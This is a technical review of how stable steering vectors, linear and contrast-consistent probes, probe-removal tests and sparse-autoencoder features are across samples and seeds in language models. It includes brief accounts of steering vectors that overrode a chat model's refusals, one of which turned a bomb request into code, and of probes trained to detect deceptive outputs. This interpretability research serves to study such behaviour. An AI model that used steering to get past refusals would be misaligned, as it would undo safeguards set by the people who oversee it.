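Braun measured how a difference-of-means steering vector changes with the number of examples used to compute it. The study used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behavior or personality trait of an AI assistant. Each question gave a pair of activations at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, one with the answer that matches the behavior and one with the answer that doesn't. For each set, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors computed from smaller random subsets of those pairs, using 25 subsets of each size. For most of the sets, the average cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

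These figures overstate how well two independent runs would agree, because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference, and because the reference is less noisy than a second small sample would be. A simple model gives an idea of the difference. If each pair's difference is the true vector plus independent noise, two vectors from separate samples of $m$ pairs have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1+r/m},$$

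where $r$ is the total variance of the noise divided by the squared length of the true vector. Under this model, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100. The 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.86. With 250 pairs, the number Braun uses for steering, a set at the 0.9 mark would reach about 0.89.

Agreement also varies between behaviors. Where steering works best, a single pair's difference is on average about twice as long as the steering vector, and where it works worst, more than four times as long. The vector is shorter because it averages differences that point in different directions and partly cancel. In the model, these ratios correspond to $r\approx3$ and $r\approx15$. The differences from two single pairs would then have a cosine of only 0.25 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Vectors averaged over two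 separate samples of 100 pairs would still agree closely, with cosines of 0.97 and 0.87. The higher agreement where steering works best fits Braun's observation that vectors for the more steerable behaviors settle faster.

Another kind of steering vector can vary even less with the choice of examples. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) use examples only to select SAE features. They choose features from different layers that are active together more often on examples of the target behavior than on contrasting examples, and whose decoder vectors point in similar directions. The steering vector for a layer is the unweighted average of the selected decoder vectors. They report that the vectors and their effect on behavior stay the same when new examples are drawn.

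This stability comes partly from the design. The decoder vectors come from a published SAE and don't change, so new examples affect the steering vector only if they change which features are selected. If two samples yield the same 30 features, their steering vectors are identical. Saadatinia and colleagues' result is therefore about which of these fixed directions are selected, and a retrained SAE might have different directions.

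### Accurate probes with different weights

The weights of probes can vary much more. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, respond to toxic online comments, and used a separate classifier to label each response as toxic or not. They trained ten probes on the model's activations, averaged over each response, using a separate sample of 500 responses for each probe. The cosine between two probes' weight vectors averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33.

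This is well above chance, which gives 0 ± 0.03 in a thousand dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. Probes made this way can still detect toxicity well. After ordinary fine-tuning, two of them ranked a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one about 96% of the time.

Wehner and Fritz give three reasons for the disagreement. Different samples capture different aspects of toxicity, many weakly correlated directions in a high-dimensional space can classify about equally well, and different samples make training converge to "different local minima".

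The last reason can't be right as stated. The probes use penalised logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum for each sample. The ten minima differ because the data differ, not because training got stuck in different local minima of the same loss.

If sampling noise causes the disagreement, probes trained on larger samples should agree more. In the simple model above, a cosine of 0.25 means that $r/m=3$. Ten times the data would raise the cosine to about 0.77, and a hundred times to about 0.97. This extrapolation is rough, especially because the penalty has less influence in larger samples. Wehner and Fritz compared probes at one sample size, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the cosines rise with more data.

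Having fewer examples than dimensions also limits agreement. A probe's fitted weights are always a weighted sum of the training activations, so 500 examples confine it to a subspace of at most 500 dimensions. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions of a 1,000-dimensional space, and two probes each come as close to the ideal direction as their own 500 examples allow. Each probe can capture only about half of the ideal direction's squared length, and their subspaces differ, so the cosine between the two probes would be about 0.5.

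### Why classifier weights are noisier than means

The different behavior of means and weights has a simple explanation. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, uses the direction

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the groups. Along an axis with variance $\sigma^2$ that is uncorrelated with the others, this just divides the difference of means by $\sigma^2$. It makes sense for a detector, because a small shift along a quiet axis can be as informative as a large shift along a noisy one.

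Logistic regression behaves similarly. If the random activations follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the reweighted average in Wenkmann and Garreau's equation for the limit is $\mu_0+\Sigma\beta_\infty$, and solving for the limit gives

$$\beta_\infty=\Big(\Sigma+\frac{\lambda}{n}I\Big)^{-1}(\bar x-\mu_0).$$

This is the discriminant direction, except that the penalty adds $\lambda/n$ to every variance.

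Dividing by $\sigma^2$ also changes which axes are noisiest. With $n$ examples in each group, the sampling error in the difference of means has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ along each axis, so it is largest where the activations vary most. After division by $\sigma^2$, the variance of the error becomes $2/(n\sigma^2)$, which is largest where the activations vary least. A typical network has many such low-variance axes, and most of them may be unrelated to the concept.

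For example, suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated axes, ten with variance 10 and the rest with variance 1, and 500 examples in each group. The concept shifts the activations along one of the ten, by four standard deviations. Assuming for simplicity that $\Sigma$ is known exactly, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Difference of means | Discriminant weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the true vector | 160 | 1.6 |
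| Expected squared sampling error | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Typical cosine between two runs | 0.97 | 0.29 |

Both columns use the same data and the same concept. The discriminant weights still classify about 96% of new examples correctly, because errors on axes where the data vary little hardly affect the scores. Within each group, the scores from two runs correlate at 0.8. If $\Sigma$ had to be estimated, that would add more noise to the weights but none to the difference of means.

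Wehner and Fritz rescaled their activations so that every coordinate had variance 1, but some axes can still have low variance if coordinates are correlated. If two rescaled coordinates have a correlation of 0.98, the axis halfway between them has variance 1.98 and the axis at right angles to it has variance 0.02. A classifier can still put large, poorly determined weights on the second axis. The loss is nearly flat along low-variance axes, so a small change in the data can move its minimum a long way. This is also why their point about many weakly correlated directions is roughly right.

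A stronger penalty reduces the noise. In the example, adding 9 to every variance raises the cosine between two runs from 0.29 to 0.92. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that stronger penalties lowered the variance of their CAVs, though part of this reduction must come from the vectors getting shorter. But raising $\lambda$ to make the direction more stable also turns $\beta_\infty$ towards the difference of means.

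Noisy weights can also undermine tests of whether a network uses a concept. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves Sudoku, mazes and other grid puzzles by repeatedly refining an internal state. By the final step, linear probes could predict facts such as whether a maze path was valid with about 90% accuracy. But removing the probe directions from the network's state affected its answers no more than removing random directions did.

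Rodrigues and Kang conclude that information can be readable from a network that doesn't rely on it. We would also expect their result if the probe weights lay mostly along directions in which the state hardly varies, because removing such a direction barely changes the state. Repeating the test with differences of means, or with probes trained on separate samples, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

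### Differences that come from choices

Some disagreement comes from the choice of method rather than from chance. For instance, classifier weights and differences of means can approach different limits. However, Wenkmann and Garreau report that the CAVs from their various methods were very similar. By the formula above, this should happen when the penalty is strong or when activations vary about equally in all the directions that matter. In other cases, the CAVs may differ.

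Braun's results are less reassuring. For each of the 36 sets of questions, Braun measured the gap between the two groups of activations, in units of their spread, along three directions: the difference of means, the discriminant direction and the weights of a logistic probe. Sets with a wide gap along the difference of means also tended to have one along the probe weights, but gaps along the difference of means and the discriminant direction were not significantly correlated. These results compare gaps, not angles, so the vectors themselves might be closer than the correlations suggest.

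The discriminant direction also completely separated the groups in an example where they overlapped along the difference of means. This is only weak evidence that the discriminant direction is better, because with 1,000 activations in this model's 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The choice of examples matters too. Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited by Wenkmann and Garreau, found that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets. Drawing new samples from a single dataset can't reveal such differences.

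Even the wording around the examples can matter. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt. Some included an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, some included five worked examples, and some included both. In the prefilled types, the prompt already contained the answer, and Braun recorded the activation at the answer. In the others, Braun recorded it just before the model would answer.

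The cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The highest, 0.61 to 0.86, were between prefilled types that added an instruction, worked examples or both. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the recording position, since a model about to choose an answer has a different task from one that has just read the answer.

Even so, the vectors had similar effects. Each type shifted the model's answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. For many pairs of types, the effects correlated at more than 0.8 across the 36 behaviors, so a behavior that was easy to steer with one vector was usually easy to steer with the other. The vectors agreed much less on individual questions. Vectors from prompts with only the five worked examples often had their strongest effects on questions where other vectors had their weakest. Depending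 on the type, between 29% and 43% of the answers moved the wrong way.

Sampling noise can't explain why the directions differ. When the prompt contained an instruction and no prefilled answer, ten pairs were enough to reach a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference in most of the 36 sets. The same was true when the prompt also included worked examples. But the vectors from these two types of prompt had a cosine of at most 0.44 with each other, so more pairs would make each vector more precise without making the two agree.

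## Can many different directions do the same job?

Braun's steering vectors from different types of prompt had similar average effects even when the angles between them were large. A 2024 experiment produced more than 800 steering vectors for one language model, all at right angles to one another, and nearly all of them made the model answer in computer code. If that many directions do the same job, a steering vector's success can't show that it is the direction the network itself uses for the concept. Probes raise a similar problem. Training a probe without labels can lead it to different concepts, and after researchers remove a probe's direction, a new probe often works as well as the old one.

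### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with 2,048-dimensional activations. It began with a steering vector $\theta_0$ of length 7, added at layer 8. This vector was found by searching for vectors that change the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. The model normally refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but with $\theta_0$ added, it responded by writing a Python class called "Bomb".

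Let $F(h)$ be the layer-16 activation, averaged over the tokens of the prompt, that results from layer-8 activations $h$. To find the $k$-th new vector, gradient descent adjusts $\theta_k$ to minimise the distance

$$\|F(h+\theta_k)-F(h+\theta_0)\|$$

on a single prompt. After every step, the algorithm removes any part of $\theta_k$ that lies along $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{k-1}$. Each new vector therefore has to imitate the first one while staying perpendicular to it and to all the others.

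The search found 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank to zero. Most of them, until well into the 800s, made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in another language such as JavaScript. After about the 1,030th, most led to refusals or made the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Up to about the 700th, the model's next-token probabilities on the bomb question were nearly the same as with $\theta_0$. The vectors also worked on other prompts.

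Each vector has to differ from all the earlier ones, so these aren't repeated runs of one procedure. They show which directions can do the job, but independent runs might still agree.

Could all 800 be noisy copies of one true "code" direction? Bessel's inequality limits how closely they can follow any single direction $u$. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ are perpendicular to one another, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2(\theta_i,u)\le 1.$$

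This is a form of Pythagoras's theorem. The shares of $u$'s squared length along the different vectors can't add up to more than the whole. With 800 vectors, the average squared cosine is at most 1/800, so the root-mean-square cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800}=0.035$. For random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, it would be about 0.022. At most 11 of the vectors could have a cosine of 0.3 or more with $u$, so the 800 can't all be noisy copies of it in any useful sense.

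They could still work through a shared direction. Suppose the model's tendency to write code depends only on how far a vector extends along $u$. This is the vector's length times its cosine with $u$, so a long vector can make up for a small cosine. The new vectors had lengths of around 20, and a vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 extends 0.7 along $u$. For example, if $u=(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt{800}$, the set of 800 vectors with length 20, one along each coordinate axis, achieves this exactly.

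Some of the results fit this explanation. Shortening the vectors to length 7, which would reduce their extent along $u$ to 0.25, restored the model's usual refusals. The average of several code vectors, once rescaled, also made the model write code. The original vector would need a cosine of only 0.1 with $u$ to extend 0.7 along it, so about 99% of its squared length might be unrelated to code. Estimating $u$ and adding it alone, at a length of about 0.7, would test the explanation directly.

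This explanation requires the rest of each vector to have almost no effect, which is puzzling because its length is almost 20. Networks may barely respond to many directions. In GPT-2, for example, steering in a uniformly random direction had much less effect than steering in a random direction drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

Another possible explanation is that the network stores common concepts redundantly. If so, rarer concepts should have fewer working vectors. But the search also seemed to find about 800 vectors that make the model answer like an alien species, and about 800 that make it produce science problems. The similar counts suggest that the number depends more on the network or the search than on the concept. Such long vectors may also push activations far outside their normal range, where the model's behavior reveals little about how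 it represents code.

Work on refusal has found similar patterns with fewer vectors. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that a single direction can control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions do so about equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different categories of refusal give different directions, but that these lead to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

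### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a general reason to expect equivalent steering vectors. A language model's last layer produces logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. For a small push, the change in the logits $o$ is approximately linear:

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv.$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Its null space is the set of vectors $v_0$ with $Jv_0=0$. Adding any multiple $\beta v_0$ of such a vector to a direction $v$ leaves its first-order effect on the logits unchanged, because $J(v+\beta v_0)=Jv$.

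Suppose activations have two coordinates and the output depends only on the first. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,10)$ then have the same effect on the output, even though $(1,10)$ is 84 degrees from $(1,0)$. Vectors with the same effect can differ only in the second coordinate. In general, equivalent vectors have the same component perpendicular to the null space, and choosing the shortest of them gives a unique answer.

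This can make repeated runs disagree when gradient descent finds the steering vector. In the linear approximation, every gradient is a combination of the rows of $J$, so training doesn't change the part of the starting vector in the null space, much as it can leave part of a probe's starting weights unchanged. Two runs from different starting vectors could find vectors that agree in the part that affects the outputs but still have a low cosine similarity. A difference of means doesn't have this problem, because its calculation doesn't use the outputs, but the outputs alone can't show that it is the only vector that works.

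The proof has a gap, however, because it treats $J$ as one fixed matrix when $J$ varies with the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalence as holding on every prompt, so the added vector must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Even one Jacobian may have no null space apart from zero, because it has far more rows (about 50,000 logits) than columns (a few thousand coordinates). Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that its effective rank is low, but effective rank ignores small singular values. A vector along a direction with a small singular value still has a weak effect, which grows with the vector's length.

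### What the tests measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered with $v$ alone and with $v+v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$, and used classifiers to score the trait in the answers to 100 new prompts. They measured the gap between the two sets of scores with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Over ten random vectors per trait, the gap averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both under the 0.2 threshold below which they treated a gap as negligible.

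Two independent sets of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the added vector had no clear effect. But adding it may have barely changed the steering vector. If $v$ has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only 11 degrees.

Similar scores also show equivalence only if steering changed the scores. If $v$ has no effect on a classifier's score, then $v$ and $v+v_\perp$ will look equivalent because neither changes the score. The reported values of $d$ compare two steered models with each other, so they can't rule this out.

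Another of the tests suggests that steering indeed had little effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared $v$ with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but $d$ never exceeded 0.26, which they take as evidence that very different directions can be equivalent. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing a steering vector reverses its first-order effect. If the principal components had strong effects, we would expect some of the ten to push the scores the wrong way and differ sharply from $v$. If they had no effect, $d$ would just measure the effect of $v$. The consistently small values of $d$ therefore suggest that $v$ itself did little to the scores.

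With 50 random directions for each trait and model, three of the ten average gaps were above the 0.2 threshold, with the highest at 0.29. In a test that used several kinds of prompt, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' scores. But $d$ is the gap divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance alone shouldn't produce such a large value.

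To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen, and treated the remaining directions as having no effect on the output. But a covariance matrix from 200 prompts has a rank of at most 199. Since Llama has 4,096 dimensions, this method must classify at least 95% of the space as null, even if the output depends on every direction. The 94.3% reported for a rank of 57 also seems to be an error, since it matches dividing by 1,000 instead of 4,096. Finally, the covariance describes how activations vary, not how the output responds to them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the null space of the covariance coincides with the directions that don't affect the output.

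Their comparison of logits is more informative, because it uses a $v_\perp$ as long as $v$ and includes the unsteered model. These are the distances between logit vectors in four of the ten cases, with the Pythagorean sum of the first two columns added for comparison:

| Model and trait | Adding $v$ to the unsteered model | Adding $v_\perp$ on top of $v$ | Replacing $v$ with a random vector | Pythagorean sum of the first two |
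|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 147.0 |

If $v_\perp$ were in the null space, the values in the second column would be close to zero. For formality in Qwen, the value is almost as large as the effect of steering itself, so the added vector changes the output.

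The second column is always smaller than the third, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but this would happen even without a null space. Replacing $v$ with a random vector $r$ removes the effect of $v$ and adds the effect of $r$, so the logits change by $Jr-Jv$. If the two effects are unrelated, the squared length of this change is about $\|Jv\|^2+\|Jr\|^2$. A random $r$ should move the logits about as much as a random $v_\perp$ of the same length, so the third column should be roughly the Pythagorean sum of the first two. It is within about 7% of that sum in nine of the ten cases, the exception being Llama's agreeableness.

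To first order, the expected trait score on one prompt depends on $v$ only through a single dot product. Testing 100 prompts puts 100 linear conditions on a vector with 4,096 coordinates, so $v$ can change along at least 3,996 dimensions with no first-order effect on those scores. The scores therefore can't determine a unique direction. But these changes may alter other things about the output, and measuring the full output on more prompts would rule many of them out. How much ambiguity would remain is an open question.

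### Truth probes trained without labels

With unsupervised probes, the ambiguity can lie in which concept they find. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find a language model's representation of truth without relying on human labels, which may be wrong or unavailable. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them and does the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. It then trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise the average of

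$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2,$$

where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two statements in a pair. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups is true, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set. They trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

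Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any binary feature of the questions can satisfy these consistency conditions perfectly, contrary to the earlier argument that few features other than truth would. For example, a feature $h(q)$ could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. If $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$, the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0.

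Their second theorem is that, given any probe and any way of classifying the questions, one can construct a new probe that gives this classification with exactly the same loss. The new probe replaces $p$ with $1-p$ for both statements in each pair where the original probe disagrees with the desired classification. The theorem uses a corrected version of the loss that treats confident "true" and confident "false" answers symmetrically.

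These theorems prove that such probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they don't prove that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. When there are fewer activations than dimensions, a linear probe usually can represent them, because it can bring the training loss close to zero for almost any labelling. It may still do badly on new questions. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4.

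To see what training does find, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla. They paired a statement that a review was positive with a statement that it was negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They then trained 50 probes that differed only in their starting weights. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance, while a substantial number of them distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

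In a subtler experiment, the prompt showed a character called Alice classifying texts by topic. Because she disliked capitalism, Alice gave wrong answers for texts about companies, but she classified the other texts correctly. Almost half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, while others predicted the correct topic. The starting weights determined which concept a probe detected. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because Alice's answers and the correct topics are both consistent across every pair.

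On ordinary data the runs often agree better. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) found an average cosine of 0.78 between CCS probes, ranging from 0.53 to 0.88 depending on the model. Probes trained with two other loss functions had an average accuracy of 73 to 74%, slightly higher than CCS in the same tests, but they pointed in quite different directions, with average cosines of only 0.14 and 0.17 with the CCS probes.

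Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS from 30 sets of starting weights on each of nine datasets. On statements about which country a city is in, the accuracy was 99% with almost no variation. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. They then replaced the training with a calculation that has no starting weights. One version looks for the unit vector $w$ that minimises

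$$\sum_i (w^\top x_i^+)(w^\top x_i^-).$$

The sum is very negative when the two statements in each pair have large scores with opposite signs. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the data, so barring ties every run gives the same direction, apart from its sign. This solution matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and elsewhere it fell between the best and worst CCS runs.

The matrix has other eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue measures how well it meets the criterion. One eigenvalue generally stood out when CCS was reliable, and the eigenvalues were more spread out when it wasn't. On COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, two stood out. The leading eigenvector was no more accurate than guessing, because it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. For example, after someone jumps a queue, one possible effect is "I confronted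 him" and the other is "I smiled at him". The second eigenvector was accurate 70% of the time. So on this dataset, removing the randomness gave the same direction every time, but for the wrong concept.

### Removing a probe and fitting another

Many different probes can detect the same concept. Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second one perpendicular to it, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes.

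In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did something similar with labelled data. They had language models argue for correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, and trained logistic probes to recognise the deceptive arguments. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, fitted a new probe, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in larger ones. They conclude that many linear directions in the models encode deception.

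But many perpendicular probes can also work when the two groups differ along only one direction. Suppose every true statement has the activation $(1,1,\dots,1)$ and every false one $(-1,-1,\dots,-1)$. Each coordinate alone is then a perfect probe, so there are as many perpendicular probes as dimensions. Removing the single direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ leaves both groups at zero, so no probe can separate them. Roger found a similar effect in real activations: removing the difference of means reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy.

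Removing the difference-of-means direction gives the two groups the same average along every direction. A linear probe can then beat chance only if the groups differ in some other way, such as in their outliers. Removing a probe's direction has much less effect. If that direction has cosine $c$ with the difference of means, the gap between the averages keeps $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length, which is 95% for $c=0.3$.

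Noisy probe weights make this worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 axes, the discriminant weights from two runs had a typical cosine of 0.29. The best possible linear probe there classifies 97.7% of examples correctly. Removing one run's weights from the activations would lower that accuracy only to 97.5%, while removing the true difference of means would lower it to 50%. The number of rounds therefore depends on how well each probe lines up with the remaining gap between the means. If each probe removes 5% of the gap's squared length, halving the length takes 27 rounds. Using fewer training examples could increase the number of rounds without any change in how the model represents deception.

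Burns argued in reply to Roger that what matters is whether the perpendicular probes classify inputs differently. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can separate them and give the same answers. One could check whether the probes classify differently by correlating their scores, especially on new kinds of input.

Information that remains after a removal also affects experiments on whether a network uses a concept. To test this, researchers often remove a probe's direction $\hat w$ while the network is running, replacing $h$ with $h-(\hat w^\top h)\hat w$, and see whether the network's performance drops. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fitted a new probe after each such removal in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd, or how many brackets are open. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe came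 within 2 percentage points of the original accuracy.

Jiang illustrates the problem with a network that stores a value $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$. If the probe reads the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves $(0,y)$. The network fails if it uses the first coordinate and is unaffected if it uses the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs $y$, because the second coordinate still contains it. Such duplication is another possible explanation for Rodrigues and Kang's finding that removing probe directions from a puzzle-solving network did no more harm than removing random ones.

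Jiang then removed one direction after another until new probes fell to chance, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On the odd-or-even task and another about combining permutations, removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy. Removing the larger subspace eliminated 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing a random subspace of the same size eliminated at most 4%, so the networks clearly depended on something in the larger subspaces Jiang had removed.

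Many of these removals were incomplete, because new probes still did better than chance at the limit of 100 removals. In one run, 23 removals brought the probes down to chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have kept the information in a non-linear form that linear probes can't read. For a concept with two values, it would be useful to also test removing the difference of means, which can bring linear probes down to chance by deleting only one direction.

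## How many sparse-autoencoder features reappear under a new seed?

Researchers usually choose the concept for a probe or steering vector before the first run, but SAE features come out of training without labels, so two runs can differ in which concepts they cover as well as in the direction for each one. Published figures for the share of features that reappear range from under 2% to over 90%. Part of this range comes from real differences between SAEs, and much of the rest from differences in how studies count reappearing features.

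### Nine runs on Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose trained their main pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 8 billion tokens. Each SAE had 32,768 features and read the output of the model's sixth MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The two runs shared 42% of their features by their strict test, which requires both the encoder and decoder vectors to match.

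They then trained seven more SAEs, and about 35% of the features in one run had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have had no match. So the features must differ widely in how often they reappear, and a large group hardly ever reappears.

The share of unique features was still falling slowly at nine runs. A power law with a constant term fitted the decline significantly better than one without, which suggests that some features would stay unique no matter how many runs were added. However, nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

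On a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 features shared only 30%.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. The researchers could estimate how often each feature reappears by comparing its run with the other 95.

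The mean rate was about 75%. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95%, meaning it had a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs. They call it unstable if its rate is at most 5%, or at most four runs. Of the features, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. For the mean to be 75%, the remaining 38% must have reappeared in about 60% of runs on average.

We compare the mean rate with Paulo and Belrose's 42% because both are the share of one run's features that we would expect to find in another run. The mean rate is much higher, at 75%. Only about a tenth of the GPT-2 features would have no match in eight other runs, compared with 35% in Pythia-160M.

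The choice of language model doesn't explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, and at layer 7 they found that 57% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. If 57% of features reappear in at least 95% of runs, two runs must share at least 54% of their features on average, which is more than 42%.

The most likely cause is the difference in matching tests. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, and in Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs, also requiring encoder vectors to match removed most of the matches. But the two sets of Pythia SAEs also take their inputs from different places in the network, which could contribute to the difference. Applying both tests to the same pair of SAEs would show whether the test is the cause.

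Whether a feature counts as "stable" also depends on the test. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs per setting and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. A feature with an 80% chance of reappearing in each run would pass that test 64% of the time, but it would almost never match in 91 of 95 runs. So the finding that 64% of features were stable on Pythia-70M doesn't show that those SAEs were more reproducible than the ones on GPT-2.

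### The same procedure on an untrained network

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on a GPT-2 with random weights. In the trained network, a large group of features remained stable over a wide range of matching thresholds. In the random network, the stable share was much smaller, and most features were unstable. So the text, the architecture and the SAE objective aren't enough to produce the agreement seen in the trained model.

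A feature that scores well on automatic interpretation, a common way of judging features, may still exist in only one run. In this test, one language model describes what activates a feature, and an evaluator model uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. Features from the random network could score highly even though they didn't reappear across seeds.

The control does not establish whether the trained network uses its stable features. Training changes the statistics of activations in many ways, and an SAE could reliably pick up a pattern that the network's later computation doesn't use.

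### Type of SAE and number of active features

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE with the same width at the same GPT-2 layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that an SAE's reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
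| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch instead of to each token, which makes almost no difference here. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits at once.

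The ReLU SAEs were by far the most reproducible, but they also reconstructed the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, though the type of SAE seems to matter even when reconstruction quality is about equal. In the table, JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80, yet it has about a third as many unstable features. The second ReLU row and the first TopK row also have nearly the same explained variance, but 0.6% of features are unstable in the ReLU SAE and 5.3% in the TopK SAE.

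Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The data-budget study by Ghosh and colleagues is consistent with this, but it's weaker evidence because some of its ReLU SAEs had over 1,000 active features per token, while its BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160.

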